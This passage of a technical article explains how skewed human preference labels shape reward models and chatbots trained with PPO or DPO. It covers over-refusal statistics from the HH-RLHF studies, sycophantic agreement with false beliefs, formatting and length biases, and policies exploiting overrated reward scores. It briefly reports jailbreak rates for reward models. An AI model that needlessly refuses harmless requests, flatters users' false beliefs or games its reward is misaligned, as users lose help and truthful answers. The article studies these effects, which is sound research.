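*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later Anthropic paper, blames the labels more directly, reporting that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. After one objectionable request, the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The team kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with an AI system's judgements, based on a short list of written principles. In tests, crowdworkers found the new models less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. However, the team had told these evaluators to prefer the less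 evasive of two equally harmless replies, and the people whose labels trained the older models had no such instruction, so part of the improvement comes from the change in standard.

### Two questions in one reward model

Anthropic trained a single reward model on both halves. To study the mixture, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the red-teaming share from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, because they had learned to score detailed answers higher or lower and did the same on data where the opposite was correct.

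Large models handled mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on the harmlessness loss tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that large models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would let them apply a different standard to each.

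This separation is hardest for borderline requests. Suppose that 80% of annotators call a detailed answer more helpful than a refusal, but only 10% call it less harmful. If half of the records come from each question, the answer wins 45% of comparisons. If 73% come from the helpfulness question, as in HH-RLHF overall, it wins 61%, so the mixture changes which response ranks first even with the same judgments.

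Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the question as hidden context, so their Borda count result applies just as it does to annotators with different tastes. They tested whether software could detect the mixture in HH-RLHF without being told which question each annotator had answered. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, each response $y$ has a mean score $\hat\mu(y)$ and a spread $\hat\sigma(y)$, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

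$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu(y_1)-\hat\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma(y_1)^2+\hat\sigma(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If annotators contradict each other about a type of response, the model can fit their choices better by widening its spread. The share of variation that the text itself explains is

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(y)^2]}$$

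This was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A second, "categorical" version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop shows that the method can detect conflicting labels but not what causes the conflict. The researchers knew the cause only because the dataset came in two labelled halves.

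They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving an answer it should refuse. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model's scores match annotators' choices on the helpfulness test data.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
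|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its range of scores. For example, a refusal with mean 0 and spread 0.5 has a cautious score of about −1.2. A harmful answer with mean 0.5 and spread 1.5 has a higher mean but a cautious score of about −3.0, so the refusal ranks higher. The benefit comes entirely from this caution, since without it the new models did worse than the standard one.

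These rates come from tests of reward models, which the researchers didn't use to train a chatbot. Caution could also make over-refusal worse, because it penalises any answer that annotators disagree about, including good answers to borderline questions. The helpfulness test wouldn't reveal this, since it uses the ordinary half of the data.

Combining datasets from different projects can create the same conflict. Movva and colleagues found that helping with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's predicted win rate by 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF, while refusing lowered it by 31 points on Arena. When they relabelled the harmful Arena examples, the reward model's safety score on the RewardBench 2 test improved by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

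### Keeping the two judgements apart

A developer can ask about both helpfulness and harmlessness for the same pair of responses and keep the labels separate instead of pooling them. Annotators for the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset (2024) judge the two independently. Its harmlessness data also record how harmful each response is on its own, so a developer can see when both responses are harmful, which Anthropic's comparisons don't show.

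The two sets of labels train two models, a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. The training method in *Safe RLHF* (2023) looks for a policy that is as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]-d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy is too harmful and falls once it is within the limit. The developer has to choose $d$ and can defend the choice, whereas with a pooled label the balance depends on how many comparisons of each kind happen to be in the dataset. In the experiments, this method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weight did.

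*PKU-SafeRLHF* also compares separate labels with a single overall preference and reports that models trained on separate labels were significantly more helpful and more harmless. But the models using single labels were trained with ordinary RLHF and those using separate labels with Safe RLHF, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Meta also kept the goals apart in Llama 2. According to *MidPO* (2025), it trained separate reward models and combined their scores with a piecewise function, a rule that calculates the final score differently in different cases. This avoids averaging two conflicting scores, but the result depends on how well the rule sorts the cases. Separate labels also don't help if the safety prompts are skewed. An earlier study of Llama 2, by some of the same researchers as the HH-RLHF audit, found that the model's excessive caution affected some demographic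 groups more than others.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Chehbouni and colleagues traced it to HH-RLHF by training three small, older models with DPO, chosen because they had little previous safety training. They trained each one on the helpfulness half, on both halves, and on both halves without prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows how often each model refused the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution:

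| Starting model | Helpfulness half | Both halves | Both, without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Refusals of unsafe prompts also rose, from under 2% to between 44% and 63%, so training on the harmlessness (red-teaming) half partly worked. But refusals of safe prompts varied widely with the group mentioned. After training on both halves, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that contained "African American" and 20% of those that contained "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness half. A model can therefore learn to associate some groups with harm because their names appear mostly in the harmlessness half.

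This experiment measures the effect of adding the harmlessness half, but that half differs from the other in its prompts, responses and the question annotators answered. The measure of refusal is also crude, because it counts phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's outputs, and some of those were apologies for not understanding. The model could still have learned this fault from the data, since so many winning replies in the harmlessness half were failures to understand.

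Lyu and Rahmani isolated the effect of labels more cleanly by training one model with DPO on the same 465 pairs under two sets of AI-made safety labels. In one set, the labelling model interpreted each prompt once and applied that reading to every response. In the other, it reinterpreted the prompt with each response. Across five training runs, the first set produced a refusal rate on harmless prompts 2.99 percentage points lower than the second, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Labels can therefore change over-refusal even when the prompts and responses stay the same. The effect was modest, though, and the model had refused 45.2% of the harmless prompts before this training.

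Other recent work suggests that missing borderline examples contribute to over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic HH-RLHF prompts. In the early and middle stages of training, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested harmless prompts written to share features with the harmful ones in the training set. Adding 248 of these balanced safety and over-refusal better than adding about 22,000 generic examples. Both experiments trained on example answers instead of comparisons, so they support this explanation for preference data only indirectly.

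NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) includes such examples by pairing a good answer to a safe prompt with a needless refusal and marking the refusal as worse. In tests of models that handle both images and text, *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) found that safety training on preferences can raise over-refusal above the starting model's level, but that training on its own dataset produced safer models with fewer needless refusals than the alternatives did. The choice of safety data therefore affects over-refusal, though it may not be the only cause. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of why models trained on correct safety labels reject harmless requests.

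These experiments all changed the labels or the training examples, but not the triage rule that produced them, so it is still an inference that a filter, an opt-out or an escalation rule affects a chatbot's refusals. To measure the effect, a developer could take a random sample of flagged prompts that are safe to show, have both ordinary annotators and the safety team judge the same responses, and train one model on each set of labels. A third model, trained without the flagged prompts, would show the effect of removing them.

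## How skewed comparisons change a reward model

A reward model learns from the recorded choices, regardless of what skewed them. If agreeable answers win more often than they should, the model learns to score agreeableness too highly, even in answers no annotator ever saw.

### How a tilt becomes a score

Suppose that a reward has two parts, a weight $w$ for one feature and a score $q$ for everything else:

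$$r(x,y) = w\,f(x,y) + q(x,y)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief the user has stated, and 0 if it corrects the user. For one record, the slope of the reward model's loss with respect to $w$ is

$$-\Big[1-\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\,\big[f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)\big]$$

If both answers agree with the user, or both correct the user, the second bracket is zero and the record has no effect on $w$. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, can change $w$. Training adjusts $w$ until the predicted win rate for agreeing answers in those pairs matches the recorded rate.

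Take an invented dataset of 10,000 comparisons, of which 300 are mixed pairs. Annotators chose the agreeing answer in 165 of the 300, or 55%. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the fitted gap and its standard error are

$$\hat w = \log\frac{165}{135}\approx 0.20, \qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{165}+\frac{1}{135}}\approx 0.12$$

So 3% of the data determines the direction of the tilt, and the estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.43, and if the population had no preference either way, a tilt this large towards agreement would still appear about one time in twenty. The other 9,700 comparisons don't narrow the interval. To halve the standard error, the developer would need about 1,200 mixed pairs.

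If the target population, given time to check the facts, would choose the correction 70% of the time, its log-odds of choosing agreement are −0.85. The preference displacement is then about 1.05, and collecting more mixed pairs does not change it.

Real reward models don't have a separate weight for agreeing with false beliefs. Suppose that users hold true beliefs in another 2,000 of the comparisons, and that the agreeing answer wins 75% of those. Agreement would then win 1,665 of 2,300 comparisons, and a model that couldn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones would learn a gap of 0.96, nearly five times as large. Most of that reward would come from cases in which agreeing was right.

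### From annotator bias to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a more flexible model that can give every answer its own score. Sycophancy, in their usage, means endorsing a user's false belief. For a prompt $x$ that contains such a belief, they measure annotator bias as the average log-odds in favour of agreement over all mixed pairs:

$$b(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

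The agreeing answer $y_1$ and the correcting answer $y_0$ both come from the reference policy. The reward gap $g(x)$ is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. The paper's Theorem 4 states that if the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce people's choices exactly, $g(x)$ is positive if and only if $b(x)$ is. This is because a perfect fit makes the difference in score for each pair equal to its log-odds, so the average difference, $g(x)$, equals the average log-odds, $b(x)$.

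A reward model can give one type of answer a lower average score even when that type wins most comparisons, because the difference in average scores depends on the average log-odds of winning, not the average win rate. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of their comparisons with corrections, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, so the model gives them a lower average score than corrections.

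Theorem 5 covers the more usual case, in which annotators' tastes differ and the fit is only approximate. If every mixed pair has a win probability between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, both in the data and in the model's predictions, and the model's predictions for those pairs are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$g(x)\;\ge\; b(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With a bias of 0.20 and probabilities between 20% and 80%, the theorem guarantees a reward for agreement only if the average error is below 3.2 percentage points. Without a limit on the error, the reward gap can have the opposite sign from the bias. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer case where the bias is +0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. In this case, comparisons between two agreeing answers or two correcting ones also affect the scores, so the rule that only mixed pairs matter is no longer exact.

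Both theorems assume unlimited data, so they describe bias but not the sampling error in the invented example. They also don't explain why annotators would favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or that the annotator may share the user's mistake. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. They don't test this conjecture.

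### How much real data favours agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for this tilt in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the human choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

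A single feature changed a response's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points when the other features were held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a response win. The effect of matching beliefs is hard to interpret because the regression didn't separate true beliefs from false ones.

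The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because ordinary pairs rarely contain falsehoods as convincing as these, each of which was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under another Anthropic reward model.

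Meta researchers revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model rate how far each response challenged or validated the user's claims, in three human datasets. The last column gives the log-odds that the more agreeable response wins, leaving out pairs that were equally agreeable:

| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Log-odds for agreement |
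|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +0.10 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a valid factual claim. The datasets differed on invalid claims about morality or relationships. Winning responses were more agreeable than losing ones by 23.4 percentage points in Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the annotation protocol, since Arena's voters pick whatever they like while Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the protocol's own effect is unknown.

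These results are evidence against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere. They are compatible with a narrower explanation, in which a reward model learns to favor agreement from many comparisons where the claim is valid, and then also favors agreement with invalid claims, as in the invented example with 2,300 comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this result in three open reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Some of these higher scores may reflect style, because the instructions that produced agreement also called for a supportive answer, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone.

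### A few hundred formatting examples

Formatting makes a cleaner experiment, because researchers can add or remove it without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with the AI-labelled UltraFeedback dataset and removed every example that contained the format they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs in which a response with bold text or a list beat the same response without it. After training reward models based on Llama-3-8B, they tested each format on 200 pairs that were identical except for the formatting:

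| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Model prefers bold text | Model prefers a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An unbiased model would score close to 50%. Less than 1% of the data, a few hundred pairs at most, was enough to create a strong preference. The percentages measure how often the model scores the format higher, not how much higher.

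The result seems less surprising given that the researchers had removed all other examples of the format. The few hundred pairs they added were the only direct evidence about it, and the formatted response won in every one. In an ordinary dataset, plain responses sometimes beat formatted ones, so the same number of added pairs would probably have less effect.

Small imbalances in ordinary data can accompany strong preferences in a reward model. FsfairX, a public model, was trained on 700,000 pairs of responses labelled by people and AI systems. Bold text appeared in 2.4% of the winning responses and 1.7% of the losing ones. Yet when Zhang and colleagues gave the model pairs that differed only in bold text, it preferred the bold version 95.5% of the time. Emojis were slightly more common in losing responses, and the model preferred the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Other researchers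 later trained a new model from FsfairX to remove several known biases. It preferred bold text less often (77.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

### Length and opening words

Longer responses also tend to win. In the human votes from Chatbot Arena that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. More complete answers are often longer, so voters may not like length for its own sake. But a reward model can learn to favor length more easily than it can learn what makes an answer complete. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy.

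Reward models can also put too much weight on how a response begins, which researchers call prefix bias. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a model on comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice, with upvotes standing in for preferences. It predicted the preferred comment 79% of the time. When they added "I am a woman." to the start of one of two identical comments, the model rated that comment higher 98.8% of the time. Adding the phrase only to the less preferred comment in each pair lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

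The bias seems to come mainly from the data. The underlying language models started with different preferences about such phrases but converged on similar ones after training on Reddit comments. Models trained on HH-RLHF instead tended to prefer responses with no added phrase.

In the legal-advice test, the model preferred a comment with any of the five identity phrases, including "I am a man" and "I am white", to the same comment without one, so the results don't show that Reddit users favour women. The model may have learned that comments with personal openings tend to get more upvotes, and then applied that pattern to sentences that people rarely write. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the phrases are artificial, and they didn't trace the preference to particular comments.

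### Why random errors do less harm

Random labeling errors do fairly little harm to reward models. Wu cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues that found them robust when fewer than 30–40% of labels were randomly wrong. Wu's own experiment shows why, and what that finding leaves out. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, swapped the winner and loser in a random share, and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

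| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |

The average reward gap between winning and losing responses shrank much faster than accuracy did. It halved once about 16% of labels had been flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. HH-RLHF already contained errors, so the total share of wrong labels was higher.

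Random swaps pull recorded preferences towards an even split, which accounts for much of the difference. With 20% of labels swapped, a response that 90% of people prefer wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. Its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, less than half, but it still wins, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. (By the same arithmetic, any gap would halve by the time 25% of labels were wrong, so this doesn't fully explain Gemma's greater tolerance.)

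A reward model's choices can also change with little effect on accuracy if corrected mistakes offset new ones. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa lost less than a point of accuracy but picked a different winner in 11% of test pairs. Its scores also depended more on length. When Wu swapped half of the labels, which leaves no information about preferences, accuracy fell by 17.4 points to chance, but rewards still correlated with response length (rank correlation 0.39).

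It also matters which pairs contain the errors. Wu compared swapping the preferences in the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps and in the 30% with the smallest. Errors in the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while errors in the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's choice changed in 40% of test pairs after errors in close pairs and in 23% after errors in clear ones. Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close pairs, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. People probably also make more mistakes on close pairs, so experiments that spread errors evenly may overstate how well reward models withstand human error.

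Wu then used the corrupted models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the uncorrupted model. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted model scored its own choices higher as the number of candidates grew. The uncorrupted model was trained on HH-RLHF's original labels, so this test measures only the damage from the swaps, not any skew already in the data.

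A model can withstand thousands of random errors yet pick up a bias from a few hundred pairs because the effect depends on how much of the evidence about a particular feature is skewed, not on the share of the whole dataset. Random swaps leave most of the evidence about each feature correct, whereas the pairs Zhang and colleagues added supplied all of the direct evidence about a format.

The 300 mixed pairs from the invented example illustrate the same point. Flipping 30 labels chosen at random, just 0.3% of the dataset, reduces the votes for agreement from 165 to 162 on average and shrinks the fitted gap from 0.20 to 0.16. If all 30 flips instead turn votes for correction into votes for agreement, agreement gets 195 votes and the gap triples to 0.62.

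### Why held-out accuracy misses the skew

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held out from training. These normally come from the same prompts, annotators and interface as the training data, so they have the same skew. A model that has learned this skew therefore gets a higher measured accuracy, whereas random errors in the test labels lower every model's measured accuracy because no model can predict them.

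Suppose the 10,000 invented comparisons have a matching test set of the same size. A model that always favours agreement is right on 165 of the 300 mixed pairs, and one that always favours correction is right on 135. If the two are equally accurate on the other pairs, the first model's overall accuracy is 0.3 percentage points higher, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick it even though it favours responses that endorse false beliefs.

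Labels from the target population would reverse the result. If 70% of that population prefers the correction, the correcting model is right on 210 mixed pairs and the agreeing one on 90. But overall accuracy would differ by only 1.2 points, because mixed pairs are a small part of the test. On the mixed pairs alone, the correcting model scores 70% and the agreeing one 30%.

Public benchmarks can miss a skew for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with one they had trained to ignore formatting. In pairs that differed only in formatting, the ordinary model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% and 53% for the corrected model. The researchers also tested both models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, after removing pairs in which only one response had bold text or a list. Yet the models' scores were within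 1.5 points of each other in three of the four categories, and the corrected model scored 4.6 points higher in the fourth, reasoning.

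## How PPO and DPO carry the skew into the model

A reward model only scores text, so its skew reaches users when a developer trains the policy on those scores. This training can turn a slight skew into a large change in behavior. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

In the invented example of 300 mixed pairs, annotators chose the answer that endorsed a false belief in 55% of pairs, so the reward model learned a gap of 0.20 in favour of agreement. Suppose that 30% of the reference policy's answers to such prompts agree with the user and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that reward depends only on agreement. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. The last column shows the result if the data had matched the target population, which prefers the correction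 70% of the time.

| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree after training | If the data had matched the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% | Under 0.01% |

Annotators preferred agreement only slightly, by 55 to 45, but at β = 0.1 the model endorses the false belief about three times in four. At β = 1, the model's odds change by the same ratio of 55 to 45, and any smaller β changes them by more. In this simple case, a preference displacement of Δ shifts the trained model's log-odds by Δ/β, so the displacement of 1.05 in the example becomes a shift of about 5.2 at β = 0.2.

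Sampling error grows in the same way. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −0.03 to 0.43, and at β = 0.1 those two values lead to agreement rates of 24% and 97%. The developer therefore can't tell from the 300 mixed pairs whether training will slightly reduce sycophancy or make it nearly universal.

### When a behavior becomes more common

Real rewards depend on much more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive a condition that covers any behavior and any reward. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the formulas below have 1/β where theirs have β.

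Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Its rate under the best policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

Subtracting the starting rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]$, and putting both terms over $Z$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

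$Z$ is always positive, so the behavior becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference policy's own responses. If $p$ is the starting rate, the change equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that show the behavior, and $m_0$ is the average over the rest.

The factor $p(1-p)$ partly protects a model that already answers accurately. If only 1% of its starting answers agree with the false belief, the same gap of 0.20 at β = 0.1 raises agreement by 6 percentage points, to 7%, instead of by 46 points.

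When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,r)/\beta$, so its direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When optimisation is strong, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. For example, if every agreeing answer scores 0.20, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 1, agreement has the higher average (0.20 against 0.05). From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 33% at β = 1 but falls to 12% at β = 0.2, because stronger optimisation heavily favours the few corrections that score 1. Similarly, a reward model that favours corrections on average may still make a chatbot more sycophantic if a few agreeing answers score very high.

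Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the software returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that the behavior's rate then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U(y)$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. Only the ranking of responses matters here, not the distance between their scores. If reward depended only on agreement, best-of-N would return an agreeing answer whenever the policy wrote at least one. With a 30% starting rate and four responses, that happens 76% of the time, however small the reward gap.

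### PPO can reach responses nobody compared

PPO approximates the best policy by generating new responses and reinforcing those that the reward model scores highly. The annotators may never have seen anything like these responses, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. Over-optimisation occurs when the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, so that scores keep rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls.

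If the reference policy writes a strange kind of answer once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above everything else, the optimal policy would write it 1.5% of the time at β = 0.2 and 69% of the time at β = 0.1. Real policies may never reach these rates, because PPO has to generate such an answer before it can reinforce it, and developers usually stop training well before the optimum. But a large training run produces enough responses to include some of the rare answers that the reward model overrates.

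Common features are even easier to exploit. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can add a list or bold text far more easily than it can improve an answer's content. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, PPO raised people's approval of answers but barely improved accuracy, which is consistent with this.

### DPO learns from the recorded pairs

DPO doesn't need a reward model's guesses, but it has to generalise from a fixed set of responses. Suppose that a share $q$ of the judgements on a pair favour the first response. As *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) sets out, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest when the difference in implicit reward is

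$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A 55% majority gives a difference of 0.20, as in a reward model. A 99% majority gives 4.6, and a unanimous one gives an infinite difference. Most preference datasets hold a single judgement per pair, so almost every pair is unanimous. A policy that memorised each pair separately could keep lowering its loss by widening the difference between the two responses, whatever the value of β.

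In practice, two things limit the difference. Similar pairs with conflicting labels share the same weights, which pulls the difference back towards the overall majority, and developers stop training after a few passes through the data. These limits are weak for a feature that always wins, as in the formatting pairs that Zhang and colleagues added to UltraFeedback, where the bold or listed version won every time. A reward model trained on the same labels also has no finite best score, but PPO applies its KL penalty to the finite scores the model has learned.

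The recorded pairs also leave much of the policy's behavior undetermined. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the DPO loss doesn't change if the policy scales down the probabilities of all the recorded responses to a prompt by the same factor and moves the lost probability elsewhere. For example, if two recorded responses have probabilities of 20% and 10%, halving both leaves the loss the same, and the freed 15 percentage points can go to any other response, good or bad.

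Kim and colleagues also find that a single training step raises a recorded response's probability if it wins more often in the data than the current policy implies, and lowers it if it wins less often. For example, a response that wins 55% of its comparisons gains probability when the policy implies a 50% win rate, but loses it when the policy implies 60%. In this analysis, the probability of a response that never appears in the data doesn't change, so DPO can't directly correct a fault that no pair contains.

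The source of the responses therefore matters more for DPO than for PPO. Kim and colleagues recommend including more high-quality responses and repeating DPO in rounds, each with new responses and a new reference policy. This approach, called online or iterative DPO, requires new preference judgments in each round. Developers often use a reward model to make them, so any skew in its scores affects every round.

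### Why preferred answers can become less likely

Real responses share words and meanings, so training on one also changes the probability of others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the winner became more likely and the loser less likely, as their theory predicts. An unrecorded answer that resembled the winner also became more likely. When they trained on many pairs at once, the probabilities of many winners fell. This effect, called likelihood displacement, caused the lost refusals that Razin and colleagues found.

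Pipano and colleagues offer an explanation based on the KL penalty. They show that solutions to a second problem, in which the penalty applies only to recorded responses, also minimise the DPO loss. If some unrecorded response has at least as high a reward as the recorded ones, every solution to this second problem cuts the probability of each recorded response to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its starting value. The condition is easy to meet, since most prompts have only two recorded responses and countless possible alternatives. The ordinary solution, with the penalty applied everywhere, minimises the same loss, so the proof shows only that DPO permits displacement.

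Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the fixed β with a separate one for each response:

$$\beta_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

If a response's probability halves, its β doubles, which resists a further fall. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit post summaries. They report less displacement than with DPO, and competitive performance.

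Displacement seems to be worst when the two responses in a pair are similar. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, note that Razin and colleagues reduced it by removing such pairs, which worked better than adding ordinary imitation training. But removing the pairs also discards whatever the model could have learned from them. Chen and colleagues instead make small random changes to the model's weights, check whether each change makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and use the successful changes to choose the direction of the update. This improved on existing methods across several families of open models, and their measurements of individual pairs are consistent with less displacement.

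Two answers that differ only in tone or formatting give researchers studying bias the clearest evidence about that feature, but DPO may handle such pairs worst. Displacement can also make a trained model behave in a way that no annotator preferred, so an unwanted behaviour doesn't prove that the human choices favoured it.

### From biased scores to bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues traced the formatting bias from the reward model into the policy. They first used best-of-N sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback plus small shares of pairs that favoured bold text (0.70%) and lists (1.40%). As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

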